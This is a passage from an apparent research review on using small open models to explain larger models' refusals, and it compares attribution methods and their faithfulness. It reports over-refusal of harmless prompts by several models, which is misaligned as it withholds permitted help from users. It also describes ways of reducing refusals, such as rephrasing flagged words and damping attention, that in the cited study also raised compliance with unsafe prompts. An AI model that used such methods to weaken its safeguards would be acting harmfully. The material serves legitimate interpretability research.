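To estimate how much agreement would remain without shared content, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's scores among segments that had the same role and position in the prompt, on questions with the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. Any agreement left after this shuffle can't come from what a segment means. The remaining agreement was 0.175, more than a third of the observed figure. Nearly all of it came from deleting the question, which makes every model less likely to give its original answer. For passage sentences alone, agreement was 0.404 before the shuffle and 0.017 after it. The models' agreement on these sentences therefore does depend on the passage's content, and 0.404 is a cleaner measure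 of that agreement than the overall figure.

Five more runs of every model showed how far noise limits the agreement between models. The correlation between runs was 0.953 for GPT-4o's scores and 0.958 for GPT-4.1's. Multiplying the two gives 0.913, the highest squared correlation possible for this pair, which was the noisiest. Correcting every pair for its own ceiling raises the median only from 0.451 to 0.455, so noise explains little of the disagreement between models. The reruns also showed that hosted models drift. About two months after the first collection, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.891 with the originals, so a surrogate checked against a hosted model may need checking again.

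The 0.718 for predictions holds up less well. Suppose two models answer every question correctly but are confident on quite different questions. Their log-odds still form two clusters, one where both are positive and one where both are negative, and a straight line through two clusters fits well. Much of the 0.718 comes from this. Leave-one-out scores avoid the problem because the gap between the clusters cancels in the subtraction. Splitting the questions by their correct answer removes it from the predictions too:

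| BoolQ questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Within a single answer, the gap nearly closes, and it reverses when both models are right. Models that give the same answer agree moderately well on which sentences support it, but their confidence levels match rather poorly.

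This weakens the claim that models agree on answers but not on reasons. In an early abstract, Chlenski and colleagues called agreement on predictions "necessary but insufficient" for transferring findings about internals to a closed model, but the later results give little reason to think it is necessary. Attribution fidelity is still middling however the questions are divided, and high prediction fidelity on a mixed set of questions doesn't show that attribution fidelity is any higher.

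Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing between surrogates. Across the 55 pairs, it gave nearly the same ranking as attribution fidelity, with a rank correlation of 0.94. A researcher with five candidate surrogates could reasonably choose the one whose log-odds best match the target's, but couldn't tell from that match how good its explanations are.

### Shared attention, different effects

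The five open models attended to much the same parts of each prompt. Even Qwen 0.5B, an outlier on predictions and leave-one-out scores, attended to the same tokens as the larger Qwen models. But one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another's leave-one-out scores.

Part of this is unavoidable, because attention has no sign. Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only the size of each segment's effect, ignoring its direction. Average attention then explained 20%, though some of that came from the question, which gets the most attention and also has the largest effect. On passage sentences it explained about 14%, and about 11% after allowing for longer sentences drawing more attention. Attention is therefore a weak predictor of how much a sentence matters and tells us almost nothing about the direction of its effect. This fits older results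 on single models. As *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts, Serrano and Smith found in 2019 that removing highly attended words often changed little, while removing barely attended ones could change a great deal.

It also helps explain why small models are good at compressing prompts for large ones, since compression doesn't require determining which way a passage shifts the large model's output.

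On passage sentences, the size of the internal change was a better guide than attention. It explained 42.5% of the variation in how much a sentence mattered to another model, compared with 10.8% over all segments. Models agreed less on the size of the change for these sentences, at 0.599. The 0.843 in the table mostly reflects the system prompt, because deleting an instruction changes every model's internal state a lot. Access to a surrogate's internals can therefore give some information about which sentences matter to a closed target, but not about whether those sentences support or count against its answer.

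Low agreement on alignment, which reflects the direction of a model's internal changes, does not by itself limit how much models can agree about reasons. On passage sentences, the open models' leave-one-out scores agreed at 0.394, while their alignments agreed at only 0.137. Scores can agree more than alignments because small internal changes contribute little to a score, whatever their direction.

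Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) reached a more hopeful result in a much larger study, *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*. They measured how much attention each token received from all the text after it, using 67 open models and 850 documents. A typical model's token ranking correlated at 0.87 with the other models' consensus for the same document, and at 0.02 with the consensus for a different document. For 16 of the models, they also used gradients to estimate each token's actual influence on later predictions, and the agreement was still 0.77.

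The paper also includes a theorem that two models must assign similar influence to each token if both respond smoothly and their next-token scores stay within δ of each other when any one token's embedding (its list of numbers) moves slightly. The difference in influence shrinks towards zero as δ and the models' curvature do. The theorem is similar to the 2ε argument in the previous section but more careful, and it also requires the models to respond alike to altered inputs, not just to give the same answer.

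I think the two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Maiorca and colleagues measure how strongly a token influences everything that follows, over the whole vocabulary, and ignore the direction of the influence. Chlenski and colleagues measure how strongly a token favors one of two answers, and which one. They also find that models agree much more on the size of a disturbance than on its direction. Explaining a refusal requires knowing the direction of a token's effect on one choice, so the lower agreement figures are the relevant ones.

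### When Qwen explains GPT-4o, and when it doesn't

A surrogate that averages 0.451 could be mediocre on every prompt, or good on some and useless on others. Chlenski and colleagues examined this using Qwen 2.5 14B, their best open surrogate for GPT-4o.

They first computed how strongly each passage sentence supported Qwen's own answer:

sᵢ = Δℓᵢ · sign(ℓ)

Qwen's "support" on a prompt is its largest sᵢ, which measures how much its answer depends on a single sentence. It can be computed without access to GPT-4o. The figures given earlier come from ranking the prompts by support. The two models shared a top sentence on 82% of the third with the most support and on 47% of the rest. The baselines of 29% for chance and 63% for word overlap (choosing the sentence that shares the most content words with the question) cover only the top third, so they don't show whether 47% is better than word overlap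 would achieve on the remaining prompts.

The models agreed much more often on prompts with high support. In the ninth of prompts with the highest support, the two models picked the same sentence 93% of the time. Across the other five hosted targets, Qwen matched the target on 76% to 86% of its top third of prompts by support and 43% to 53% of the rest. With Llama 3.1 8B as the surrogate, the ranges were 70% to 84% and 42% to 48%.

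Hosted models agreed with each other no better than Qwen agreed with them. Pairs of hosted models shared a top sentence 78% of the time on Qwen's top third of prompts and 49% of the time on the rest. The small open model predicted GPT-4o's top sentence about as well as another company's flagship would have, which suggests that the lower agreement on the remaining prompts is due to the prompts rather than the surrogate's size.

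A surrogate's confidence does not help pick out the prompts on which it can be trusted. On the third of prompts where Qwen was most confident, its top sentence matched the target's 57% of the time, compared with 61% on the rest (medians over the six targets). Higher confidence did not improve the match for any of the twelve pairs of surrogate and target. A model can be confident in an answer without relying on any one sentence, and Qwen's high-confidence prompts tended, if anything, to have low support.

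Two limits on the good cases bear directly on refusals.

Most of them are "true" answers. High support made a big difference on prompts that Qwen answered "true", where the match was 80% to 90% compared with 40% to 56%. On "false" answers, the match was 53% to 68% compared with 44% to 52%. A passage usually makes a statement true by asserting it, but often makes it false by never mentioning it, and deleting sentences can't show the importance of missing information.

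A surrogate also can't be used to explain mistakes that it doesn't make. When a target answered wrongly and Qwen gave the same wrong answer, they shared a top sentence on 66% to 80% of Qwen's high-support prompts. When the target answered wrongly but Qwen answered correctly, this fell to 40% to 49%, no better than on low-support prompts. This supports the previous section's screening procedure, which discards a proxy's explanation whenever the two models' answers differ. But it also makes surrogates less useful for studying over-refusal, because an over-refusal is a mistake that the surrogate often won't share.

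### What family and size predicted

Choosing a surrogate from the same model family made little difference on BoolQ sentences, although the case for surrogates is supposed to be strongest within a family. Prediction fidelity was 0.710 within families and 0.726 across them, and attribution fidelity was 0.489 within and 0.439 across. On WinoGrande, attribution fidelity was higher across families (0.167) than within them (0.077).

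Model family mattered more for single words, where attribution fidelity was 0.258 within families and 0.161 across them. Between open surrogates and hosted targets, it was 0.280 within families and 0.128 across them, but the 0.280 is based on only three pairs, all of them Llama 3.1 8B with a larger Llama. If that ratio holds with more pairs, a same-family surrogate is worth having for word-level questions, though 0.280 still isn't a good score.

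Size mattered mainly for the smallest models. An earlier version of the study placed a boundary at about 3 billion parameters. Qwen 0.5B was a very poor substitute for Qwen 14B, while the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter models could mostly predict one another's scores better than a constant guess would. There is little evidence that size matters above that boundary. Llama 3.1 8B did nearly as well as Qwen 14B at finding GPT-4o's top sentence on high-support prompts (79% and 82%), and the two models differ in more than size.

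Agreement was worst when the researchers changed the instructions instead of the evidence. They gave every model ten alternative system prompts on 400 questions from the hardest round of ANLI and measured how each prompt shifted the log-odds. The new prompts made the models' predictions more alike, raising the average squared correlation from 0.385 to 0.480, but the figure for the shifts was only 0.092. It was only 0.095 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which come from the same company and had a prediction fidelity of 0.840 under these prompts. Testing a new system prompt on an open model may therefore not reliably show whether it will make a closed model refuse less.

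### How far this carries over to refusals

Chlenski and colleagues did not measure refusals, and there are reasons to expect both worse and better agreement than they found.

The main reason to expect less agreement on refusals, which also applies to AttriBoT, is that the text determines the answer to a reading question, while a refusal depends on each developer's safety training. Chlenski and colleagues also noticed that the gap between "true" and "false" log-probabilities appears only in models that have been through instruction tuning, the later training stage that teaches a model to follow requests. They speculate that this stage may be why models share internals but differ in their reasons. Refusal comes from the same stage, so if they are right, models' reasons for refusing should differ at least as much, though this inference is also a guess.

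However, the word-level figure of 0.168 may be too pessimistic for refusals. Deleting one word from a Wikipedia passage usually changes very little, and models naturally rank many tiny effects differently. A refused request is often a dozen words long, with one or two that plausibly matter, so it looks more like the high-support prompts, where surrogates did well. A refusal that depends on an alarming phrase also resembles a "true" answer, which rests on something in the text. A decision to comply is more like a "false" answer, since it may rest on the absence of anything worrying. If the analogy is sound, surrogates should be better at explaining why both models refused than why both answered.

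The method is also harder to apply to open-ended requests than to BoolQ, where the reply is one of two words. If a model is nearly certain to refuse a request, its 19 most likely tokens may not include any compliant opening, and the log-odds can't be computed. Missing tokens were already a problem on BoolQ. For pairs that included GPT-4.1, a quarter of the deletions had to be dropped, and they were the ones on which a hosted model was most confident. When the researchers instead filled the gaps with an extreme value, attribution fidelity between open and hosted models fell from 0.404 to 0.165, a drop they attributed to the filled-in values rather than to the models. Plainly harmful requests would produce many more of these gaps.

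The result about mixed questions carries over most directly because it is arithmetic. Refusal test sets tend to combine obviously harmful requests with obviously harmless ones. Two models with ordinary safety training will refuse nearly all of the harmful requests and answer nearly all of the harmless ones, so their log-odds will form two clusters and their prediction fidelity will look excellent, whichever words drive the decisions. To test a surrogate, a researcher should compute agreement on the leave-one-out scores within one group, such as harmless requests that contain an alarming word.

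## Are the scores accurate even within one model?

A surrogate's importance scores can explain the target's decisions only if they explain the surrogate's own. If neither model's scores show what drove its own decision, a close match between them doesn't explain why either model refused. Researchers test whether scores are faithful to a model by changing the prompt and checking whether the output changes as the scores predict.

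### Four tests and their weaknesses

To draw a deletion curve, a researcher removes words from the prompt a few at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and records how the output changes. If the scores are accurate, the output changes a lot early on. For an insertion curve, the researcher starts with an empty prompt and adds the highest-scoring words first, so accurate scores restore the original output quickly. Both curves test how the scores rank the words, but not the sizes of the scores. They also need to be compared with curves made by removing or adding words in random order, because almost any output changes once enough text is gone.

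Predicting the output under random removals tests the sizes too. Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove each piece of the text with probability one half, many times over, and add up the scores of the pieces that remain. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between these sums and what the model did:

LDS = ρ( probability of the original reply, sum of the remaining scores )

This assumes that the effects of words add up. In the earlier prompt with two redundant alarming words, each word has a Shapley score of 1, so removing one should lower the log-odds by 1, but it doesn't lower them.

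A third approach is to train a model to refuse whenever a rare code word appears, then check whether that word gets a high score. The researcher knows what causes the refusal, but a planted trigger is usually one word with a huge effect. A method that identifies it may still fail on a refusal that depends on how several ordinary words combine.

The easiest test compares the scores with words that people have marked as important. This measures plausibility, which is agreement with human judgment, but a plausible explanation can be unfaithful. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) measured the correlation between faithfulness and overlap with human-marked words on about 400 examples for each of three models, and found it was below 0.04 in absolute value. The sample could have missed a correlation weaker than about 0.14, the paper's estimated detection limit.

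### Deleting words produces unnatural prompts

Deleting "kill" from the Python question leaves "How do I a Python process". If the refusal log-odds fall, the reason may be that the alarming word is gone or that the sentence no longer makes sense. The problem is worst for short requests, where every word matters to the grammar.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this objection in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that scores predict the effects of an edit and that the model has trained on inputs edited in that way. Chat models don't normally train on prompts with words deleted, so their deletion scores would fail this definition however well they predicted the effects of deletions. The definition seems too strict for practical use, but the objection behind it is reasonable.

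Deletion can also miss a word's influence. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that deletion tests are unreliable for language models because a model may ignore the text and answer from memory. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* gives the same reason why removing sentences had a limited effect in its tests. Memory matters less for refusals, since only the prompt contains the request, but a model can often infer a deleted word from the words around it.

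Replacing words avoids some of this. Basu and Chakraborty compared replacing words with deleting them on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four tasks: two sets of film reviews, news topics, and e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples, and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They did the same for 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserved less of the prediction than the top-scoring tokens did, so 50% is chance.

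On e-SNLI, the same attention scores from Llama 3.2 3B had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under replacement. Most differences were much smaller, with a median of 1.7 percentage points on short texts, and Qwen 2.5 7B had a win rate of about 77% on e-SNLI under either edit. But in 5 of the 28 attention comparisons, switching between deletion and replacement moved the result across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. A researcher can't tell whether the choice of edit changes the result without running both tests.

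Random replacements can also produce nonsense. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over the words that would fit the gap, weighting each by how likely the model considers it:

Aᵢ = log P(R | x) − log Σ_w P(w | rest of x) · P(R | x with w in place of word i)

Here R is the model's reply and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In the Python question, verbs such as "start", "stop" and "run" would probably get much of the weight, so the score for "kill" would measure the effect of choosing that verb over a typical one. That is close to what a developer investigating a refusal wants to know, but computing it takes a lot of computation. Shilpika and colleagues tried it on only seven prompts, none likely to provoke a refusal, with eight models of at most 1.7 billion parameters.

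### Random scores are hard to beat

Basu and Chakraborty's deletion tests covered 56 combinations of model, task and scoring method, and in 18 of them the scores beat fewer than half of the random token sets. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients, half of all the gradient combinations. Some of these results were close enough to 50% to be chance, but GPT-2's gradient scores on e-SNLI beat only 29.5% of the random sets. Gradients often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence.

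These were simple gradients. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, also tested integrated gradients, on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They deleted or inserted 5% of the tokens at a time and recorded how often the model's answer differed from its original one. These are the average areas under the curves for two film-review datasets and BoolQ:

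| Scoring method | Llama, deletion (higher is better) | Llama, insertion (lower is better) | Mistral, deletion | Mistral, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.150 | 0.283 | 0.162 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.276 | 0.152 | 0.302 | 0.143 |
| Simple gradients | 0.246 | 0.152 | 0.259 | 0.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.245 | 0.153 | 0.252 | 0.152 |
| Random | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.238 | 0.224 |

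Value Zeroing blanks out each token's representation inside the model and measures the effect. It did best on Llama but took 45 seconds per review, compared with 6 for integrated gradients and 0.3 for attention.

Integrated gradients clearly beat random scores on insertion but only slightly on deletion. On Llama, its whole advantage on deletion came from BoolQ, and it was slightly worse than random on both sets of reviews. It seems better at finding words that are sufficient to produce an answer than words that are necessary for it. Necessary words matter more for over-refusal, because a developer wants to know which word to change so that the model answers.

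The tests used to check these scores have had faults too. Some blank out tokens at random, using each token's score as its chance of being kept. With Llama on film reviews, an earlier version of this test rated random scores higher (0.132) than integrated gradients (0.089). Huang and Chan traced the difference to the amount of text left, which was about 80 words per review for random scores and 18 for integrated gradients. When they made every method keep the same expected amount of text, random scores had the lowest average result.

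They also ran Llama 3.1 70B, which is closer in size to the models people want explained. When the test kept the important tokens, random scores again came last. When it removed them, random scores (0.377) scored higher than integrated gradients (0.366) and two other gradient methods, while attention reached 0.416. These results give no evidence that a bigger model is easier to explain.

### Raw attention and fitted attention are different instruments

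Attention does better in these benchmarks than its reputation suggests, but it isn't reliable across models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that average attention gives good scores for some models and very poor ones for others, including Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. They explain that attention heads do different jobs, so averaging mixes useful heads with useless ones. When Phi answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head attended to the distances of his three kicks, while others attended to apparently unrelated parts of the passage.

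Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head:

scoreᵢ = Σ θ_lh · (attention to piece i from head h in layer l)

Plain averaging is the special case in which every θ is equal. Fitting the coefficients meant removing random parts of 2,000 examples, 32 times for each example, and choosing the θ values whose scores best predicted the effects. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. Scoring a new prompt then takes less than half the time of a single run.

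AT2 consistently beat average attention and simple gradients on Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. It did about as well as a method that fits a new formula to many deletions for each example. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself, which suggests that the useful attention heads are mostly the same across these tasks.

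Raw attention records where a model draws information from, while fitted attention uses attention to predict what deletion would do. The finding that one model's attention hardly predicts another's leave-one-out scores is about raw attention, so it doesn't show that fitted attention would fail in the same way.

Fitted attention inherits the weaknesses of deletion because it is trained and tested on deletions. Refusals pose a further problem because each head has only one coefficient. A head that attends equally to "kill" and "Python" pushes both words' scores in the same direction, even if one word provokes the refusal and the other prevents it. The scores could then differ correctly only if other heads attended to the two words differently. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested summaries, questions about texts, reasoning and opinion questions, but not refusals, so whether other heads do this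 is unknown.

A researcher could in principle train a surrogate on importance rather than on decisions by fitting an open model's heads to a closed model's deletion effects. They didn't try this, and it would take tens of thousands of replies from the closed model.

### What exactly is a refusal score explaining?

Scoring how much each token contributed to a refusal requires choosing which part of the reply to explain. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) shows that the same method gives different scores depending on that choice, because the words a model has already written also influence the next ones. Once a reply begins "I'm sorry, but I", those words may explain the following "can't" better than anything in the prompt.

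Looking only at the opening of a response avoids this but introduces error. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the log-probability of "I can't" as its measure of refusal in Llama 3.2 3B. About 88% of the model's refusals fitted this measure. On a balanced sample, a refused prompt scored higher than an answered one only 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Any importance score computed from this log-probability therefore starts with a good deal of noise.

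*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly found that a fast gradient method that works for single-token outputs struggled to identify the internal features behind refusals, which run over many tokens.

Tracing influence through the model's reply may make the scores more accurate. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links the prompt to the words a model generates, and those words to the ones that follow. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, this method beat ordinary scores in all 40 sentence-deletion tests, by an average of 11%. The tests used reasoning and factual questions, but the method should suit models that reason before deciding whether to refuse.

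### Finding the marked word in over-refusals

Yuan and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of scoring methods on refusals. Language models wrote their 580 prompts, and people filtered and corrected them. Of these, 340 are harmless and 240 are unsafe, and each has one or more marked trigger words. The researchers then checked how often three methods picked out the marked words in Llama 3.1 8B:

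| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.76 |
| Feature ablation (masking one token at a time) | 0.71 |

These are good scores for finding alarming words. They are weak evidence about what the model used.

Llama 3.1 8B answered 91.6% of the harmless prompts, so the marked word in each of those can't have caused a refusal. It may have pushed the model towards refusing, but another word could easily have decided the outcome, as "Python" did in the worked example. A simple list of alarming words might also match the marks well without using the model at all, and Yuan and colleagues did not include one for comparison.

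The ranking of the methods is also ambiguous. Feature ablation directly measures what happens when a token is masked. Its lower accuracy could mean that it is a poor method, or that the marked word often wasn't the one with the largest effect. A method can also score well because it favors keywords. *DMDIntel* (2026) reports that integrated gradients, on a hate-speech dataset, concentrated on a few toxic words and missed words that mattered in context. An annotator looking for triggers would tend to pick the same words.

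Acting on the scores is a better test. Yuan and colleagues took the words that SHAP flagged and tried three remedies: telling the model to ignore those words, having a language model rephrase the request to avoid them, and reducing the model's attention to them. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model answered, harmless first and unsafe second:

| Model | No change | Ignore the words | Rephrase | Reduce attention |
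|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 94.0 / 39.0 | 95.4 / 40.5 | 97.9 / 43.2 | 96.8 / 50.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.8 / 28.5 | 92.1 / 30.5 | 97.5 / 32.0 | 96.4 / 44.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.4 / 65.0 | 91.5 / 68.5 | 96.8 / 68.0 | 93.6 / 78.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.6 / 68.5 | 93.0 / 71.0 | 98.7 / 70.0 | 96.0 / 71.5 |

Every remedy made every model answer more harmless prompts, so acting on SHAP's output did change refusals. It is less clear how much SHAP's choice of words contributed. Telling the model to ignore a flagged word depends most directly on that choice, and it had the smallest effect on harmless prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, it cut their refusal rate from 8.4% to 7.0%, while rephrasing cut it to 1.3%. But rephrasing can change the whole request, and the model might answer a clearer request whichever words SHAP had flagged.

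The missing control is to apply the same remedies to randomly chosen words. If telling a model to ignore "Christmas" works as well as telling it to ignore "strangle", the effect comes from the instruction itself and not from the choice of word.

The results on unsafe prompts suggest the same. Reducing attention raised compliance with these prompts by 11 to 15.5 percentage points in three of the four models. This was a larger increase than for harmless prompts, though compliance with harmless prompts had less room to rise. Reducing attention may therefore weaken refusal in general rather than correct a particular mistake.

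Similar evidence exists for guard models, which classify prompts as safe or unsafe before another model sees them. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), deleting the phrases that a guard cited as its reasons made it less confident that the prompt was unsafe, and deleting all of them had a larger effect than deleting one. Here too, none of the four deletion settings removed random phrases.

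### Swapping words in EvoRefuse

*EVOREFUSE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used gradients to study harmless prompts that Llama 3.1 8B refuses. One asks for a recipe for "a dangerous cake that could explode with flavor". "Dangerous" and "explode" had the largest gradients, and when the researchers changed them to "bold" and "burst", the model answered. It also answered when they changed "bomb the test" to "fail the test". Across the whole set, words such as "manipulate", "exploit" and "fraud" got the highest scores, and Wu and colleagues concluded that the model relies on alarming words and neglects the context.

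The swaps are better evidence than the gradients. A swap leaves a natural sentence with much the same meaning, so a broken prompt can't explain the change. A gradient's size shows only that the output is sensitive to a word, not whether the word pushes towards refusal.

Still, these are a handful of selected examples, and the researchers don't report how often the highest-scoring word was the one that mattered. The cake example changes two words at once, so it can't show whether either change alone was enough. The researchers also used a system prompt that encourages refusals and a temperature of 1, at which a single reply from this model is not always reliable.

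The choice of prompts matters more. Wu and colleagues generated them partly by adding sensitive words, and kept the versions they estimated Llama 3.1 8B was most likely to refuse, so sensitive words were bound to be important in many of them. The results show that such words can cause over-refusal in this model, but not how often they cause the refusals that ordinary users see.

### How errors in both models lower their agreement

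Unfaithful scores also distort comparisons between models. Suppose that a model's scores are partly the real influence of each word and partly error. The reliability of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from real influence. If the errors in the two models are unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If a small model's scores have a reliability of 0.6 and a large model's have 0.7, and the words have exactly the same real influence in both, the true correlation is 1 but the observed correlation is √0.42, or about 0.65. Its square, 0.42, is close to the median of 0.451 that Chlenski and colleagues found for sentences. A figure like theirs could therefore result from imperfect scores alone or from real differences in what influences each model.

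Chlenski and colleagues' correction for noise doesn't settle this, because they measured the noise by repeating the same runs. If a broken sentence confuses an open model, the model will give the same misleading score every time, so the score will look perfectly reliable.

Scoring the same words in two ways, for example by deleting each word and by replacing it with another that fits, gives a better estimate. If both methods are equally reliable and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between their scores within one model estimates their reliability. Suppose the reliabilities for the two models are again 0.6 and 0.7, and the two models' scores correlate at 0.52. Dividing 0.52 by 0.65 gives a true correlation of about 0.8.

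The correction fails if the two models make the same errors. When a deletion confuses both models in the same way, their scores agree for a reason that has nothing to do with why they refuse. Shared errors add a second term:

observed = true × √(rel. A × rel. B) + error correlation × √((1 − rel. A)(1 − rel. B))

With the same reliabilities, a true correlation of zero and an error correlation of 0.8, the measured correlation between the models would still be 0.28. Measured agreement can therefore be too high as well as too low. Researchers should repeat the comparison with natural replacements and check whether the agreement changes before they use deletion scores to draw conclusions about what drives two models' decisions.

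## Do small and large models react to the same words when they refuse?

Chlenski and colleagues found poor agreement between models on the importance of single words, but their prompts were reading questions. The closest comparison on refusals comes from Zhang and colleagues, who scored tens of thousands of words on eight open models and checked whether the scores predicted refusals. Five of the models are from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, with 0.8, 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The other three, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, Google's Gemma 4 E2B and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, are all small.

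The researchers began with a few words chosen in advance. They added an unrelated, alarming word to each of 130 harmful requests that all eight models sometimes answered. Every model refused more often when the word came at the end. The increase was 10 percentage points in Qwen3.5-0.8B, 37 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 49 in the 27-billion-parameter model, so the larger models in this family reacted more strongly to the added word.

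In a second test, the researchers replaced one important word in harmless prompts with a synonym and gave all eight models the same rewritten prompts. Refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 points, including 22 points in the largest model, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. Some of the drop came from changes in meaning. GPT-6 Luna judged only 61% of the rewritten prompts to be the same request as the original, and Claude Haiku 5.5 judged 79% to be the same. On the prompts that both judged to be the same, refusal rates fell by 2 to 16 points.

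So some words affect every model. To find out how similar the models are across a whole vocabulary, Zhang and colleagues needed a score for each word.

### How to score every word

The score depends on a refusal direction, which is a direction in a model's internal activations along which movement raises or lowers refusal. Zhang and colleagues built one for each model:

1. They paired 24 harm-related words with neutral words of matching length, such as "illegal" with "compass".
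2. They appended each word to each of 96 prompts and recorded the model's internal state just before its reply.
3. They subtracted the state for the neutral word from the state for the harm-related word.
4. They averaged these differences over all the prompts and pairs.

For prompt p and word pair w, the difference is

D_pw = h(p with harm word) − h(p with neutral word) = μ + A_p + B_w + I_pw

Here h is the internal state, and μ is the overall average, which gives the direction. A_p, B_w and I_pw are the parts specific to the prompt, the word pair and their combination. In Qwen3.5-4B, μ accounted for 30% of the total squared size of the differences, and B_w for only 15%. Most harm-related words therefore push the model's state in a similar direction, whatever they mean.

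The direction also predicted refusal on prompts and words not used to build it. The further an inserted word moved a model's state along that model's own direction, the more refusal rose. The rank correlation ranged from 0.32 in Qwen3.5-0.8B to 0.77 in Qwen3.5-9B, and was 0.69 in Qwen3.5-27B. Adding the direction directly to the internal state, with no extra word in the prompt, raised refusal by 4 to 39 points. Random directions of the same size changed refusal by at most 2 points, so the direction helps cause refusals.

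To score a word, Zhang and colleagues appended it to a set of prompts and measured the movement along the direction:

score of w = average over prompts of [ position with w − position without w ] / standard deviation

They scored 71,583 words this way for Qwen3.5-4B, using 48 harmless prompts that the model usually refuses. The prompts came from OR-Bench, a large collection of harmless requests that look harmful. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes scored highest.

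A score in this table measures the effect of adding a word to the end of unrelated prompts, whereas a leave-one-out score measures the word's effect within one particular request. "Kill" therefore has the same score whether someone is asking about killing a Python process or killing a person. If two models have different tables, they probably also react differently to words in real requests, but matching tables wouldn't guarantee matching leave-one-out scores.

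### Can one model's scores predict another model's refusals?

The most useful test for a surrogate is whether its word scores predict what the target does. For each model, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 words from across the table, appended them to new prompts that the model refused about half the time, and measured the change in refusal. They then ranked the words by the model's own table and by the Qwen3.5-4B table. The figures are rank correlations with the measured changes:

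| Model | Own table | Qwen3.5-4B table |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.92 | (same table) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.91 | 0.72 |

A model's own table did better than the borrowed one in five of the seven comparisons. On average, the models' own tables scored 0.80 and the borrowed one scored 0.72. The gap was about 0.2 for Qwen3.5-0.8B and Phi-4-mini, and 0.08 or smaller in either direction for the others. With 40 words, those smaller gaps could easily be chance.

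Qwen3.5-27B is the most relevant case because it is the only target much larger than the surrogate. The 4-billion-parameter model's table predicted the 27B model's refusals at 0.70, compared with 0.78 for the 27B model's own table. This is good evidence that a small model can identify many of the words that affect a larger one from the same family and generation. But the models people most want explained are much larger than 27 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test any models above that size or any closed models.

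The way Zhang and colleagues picked the 40 words also makes these correlations hard to generalize. They chose 24 words that the two tables placed in similar positions, ranging from the bottom 1% to the top 1%. Any table that gets the extremes right will rank such words well, and on Qwen3.5-4B all four tables they tried reached a correlation of at least 0.91 on them. They picked the other 16 because the two tables disagreed about them, which makes the difference between the tables look larger than it would for ordinary words. The words in a typical over-refused request are probably closer together in the table than the first group, and the tables probably disagree about them less than about the second.

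### How similar are the tables?

Comparing whole tables avoids this problem. The seven other tables' rank correlations with the Qwen3.5-4B table ranged from 0.36 (Phi-4-mini) to 0.76 (Qwen3.5-9B), and their correlations with each other ranged from 0.29 to 0.81. The Qwen3.5 models agreed most with one another. Squaring 0.36 and 0.76 gives about 0.13 and 0.58, compared with the median of 0.168 for single words in reading questions. The measures differ too much for a close comparison, but models don't seem to agree unusually poorly on refusal words, at least within a family.

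Sixty words were in the top 1% of all eight tables. The top 1% of each table holds about 716 words, so the shared words are roughly a twelfth of each model's list. The overlap can be this small even if the models agree closely, because a word has to make all eight lists to count. If all eight models really had the same top 716 words, but measurement error made each table independently miss about a quarter of them, only about 72 words would appear in all eight. If the tables were unrelated, the expected number would be practically zero. The overlap therefore shows that the models share a core of trigger words, but it is a poor measure of that core's size.

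Noise could also have lowered the correlations, because the seven other tables rest on only eight prompts each. The size of this effect can be estimated from Qwen3.5-4B, for which Zhang and colleagues split the 48 prompts into two halves and found that the resulting tables correlated at 0.95. The standard formula for the reliability of an average over k prompts is

R(k) = k·r / [ 1 + (k − 1)·r ]

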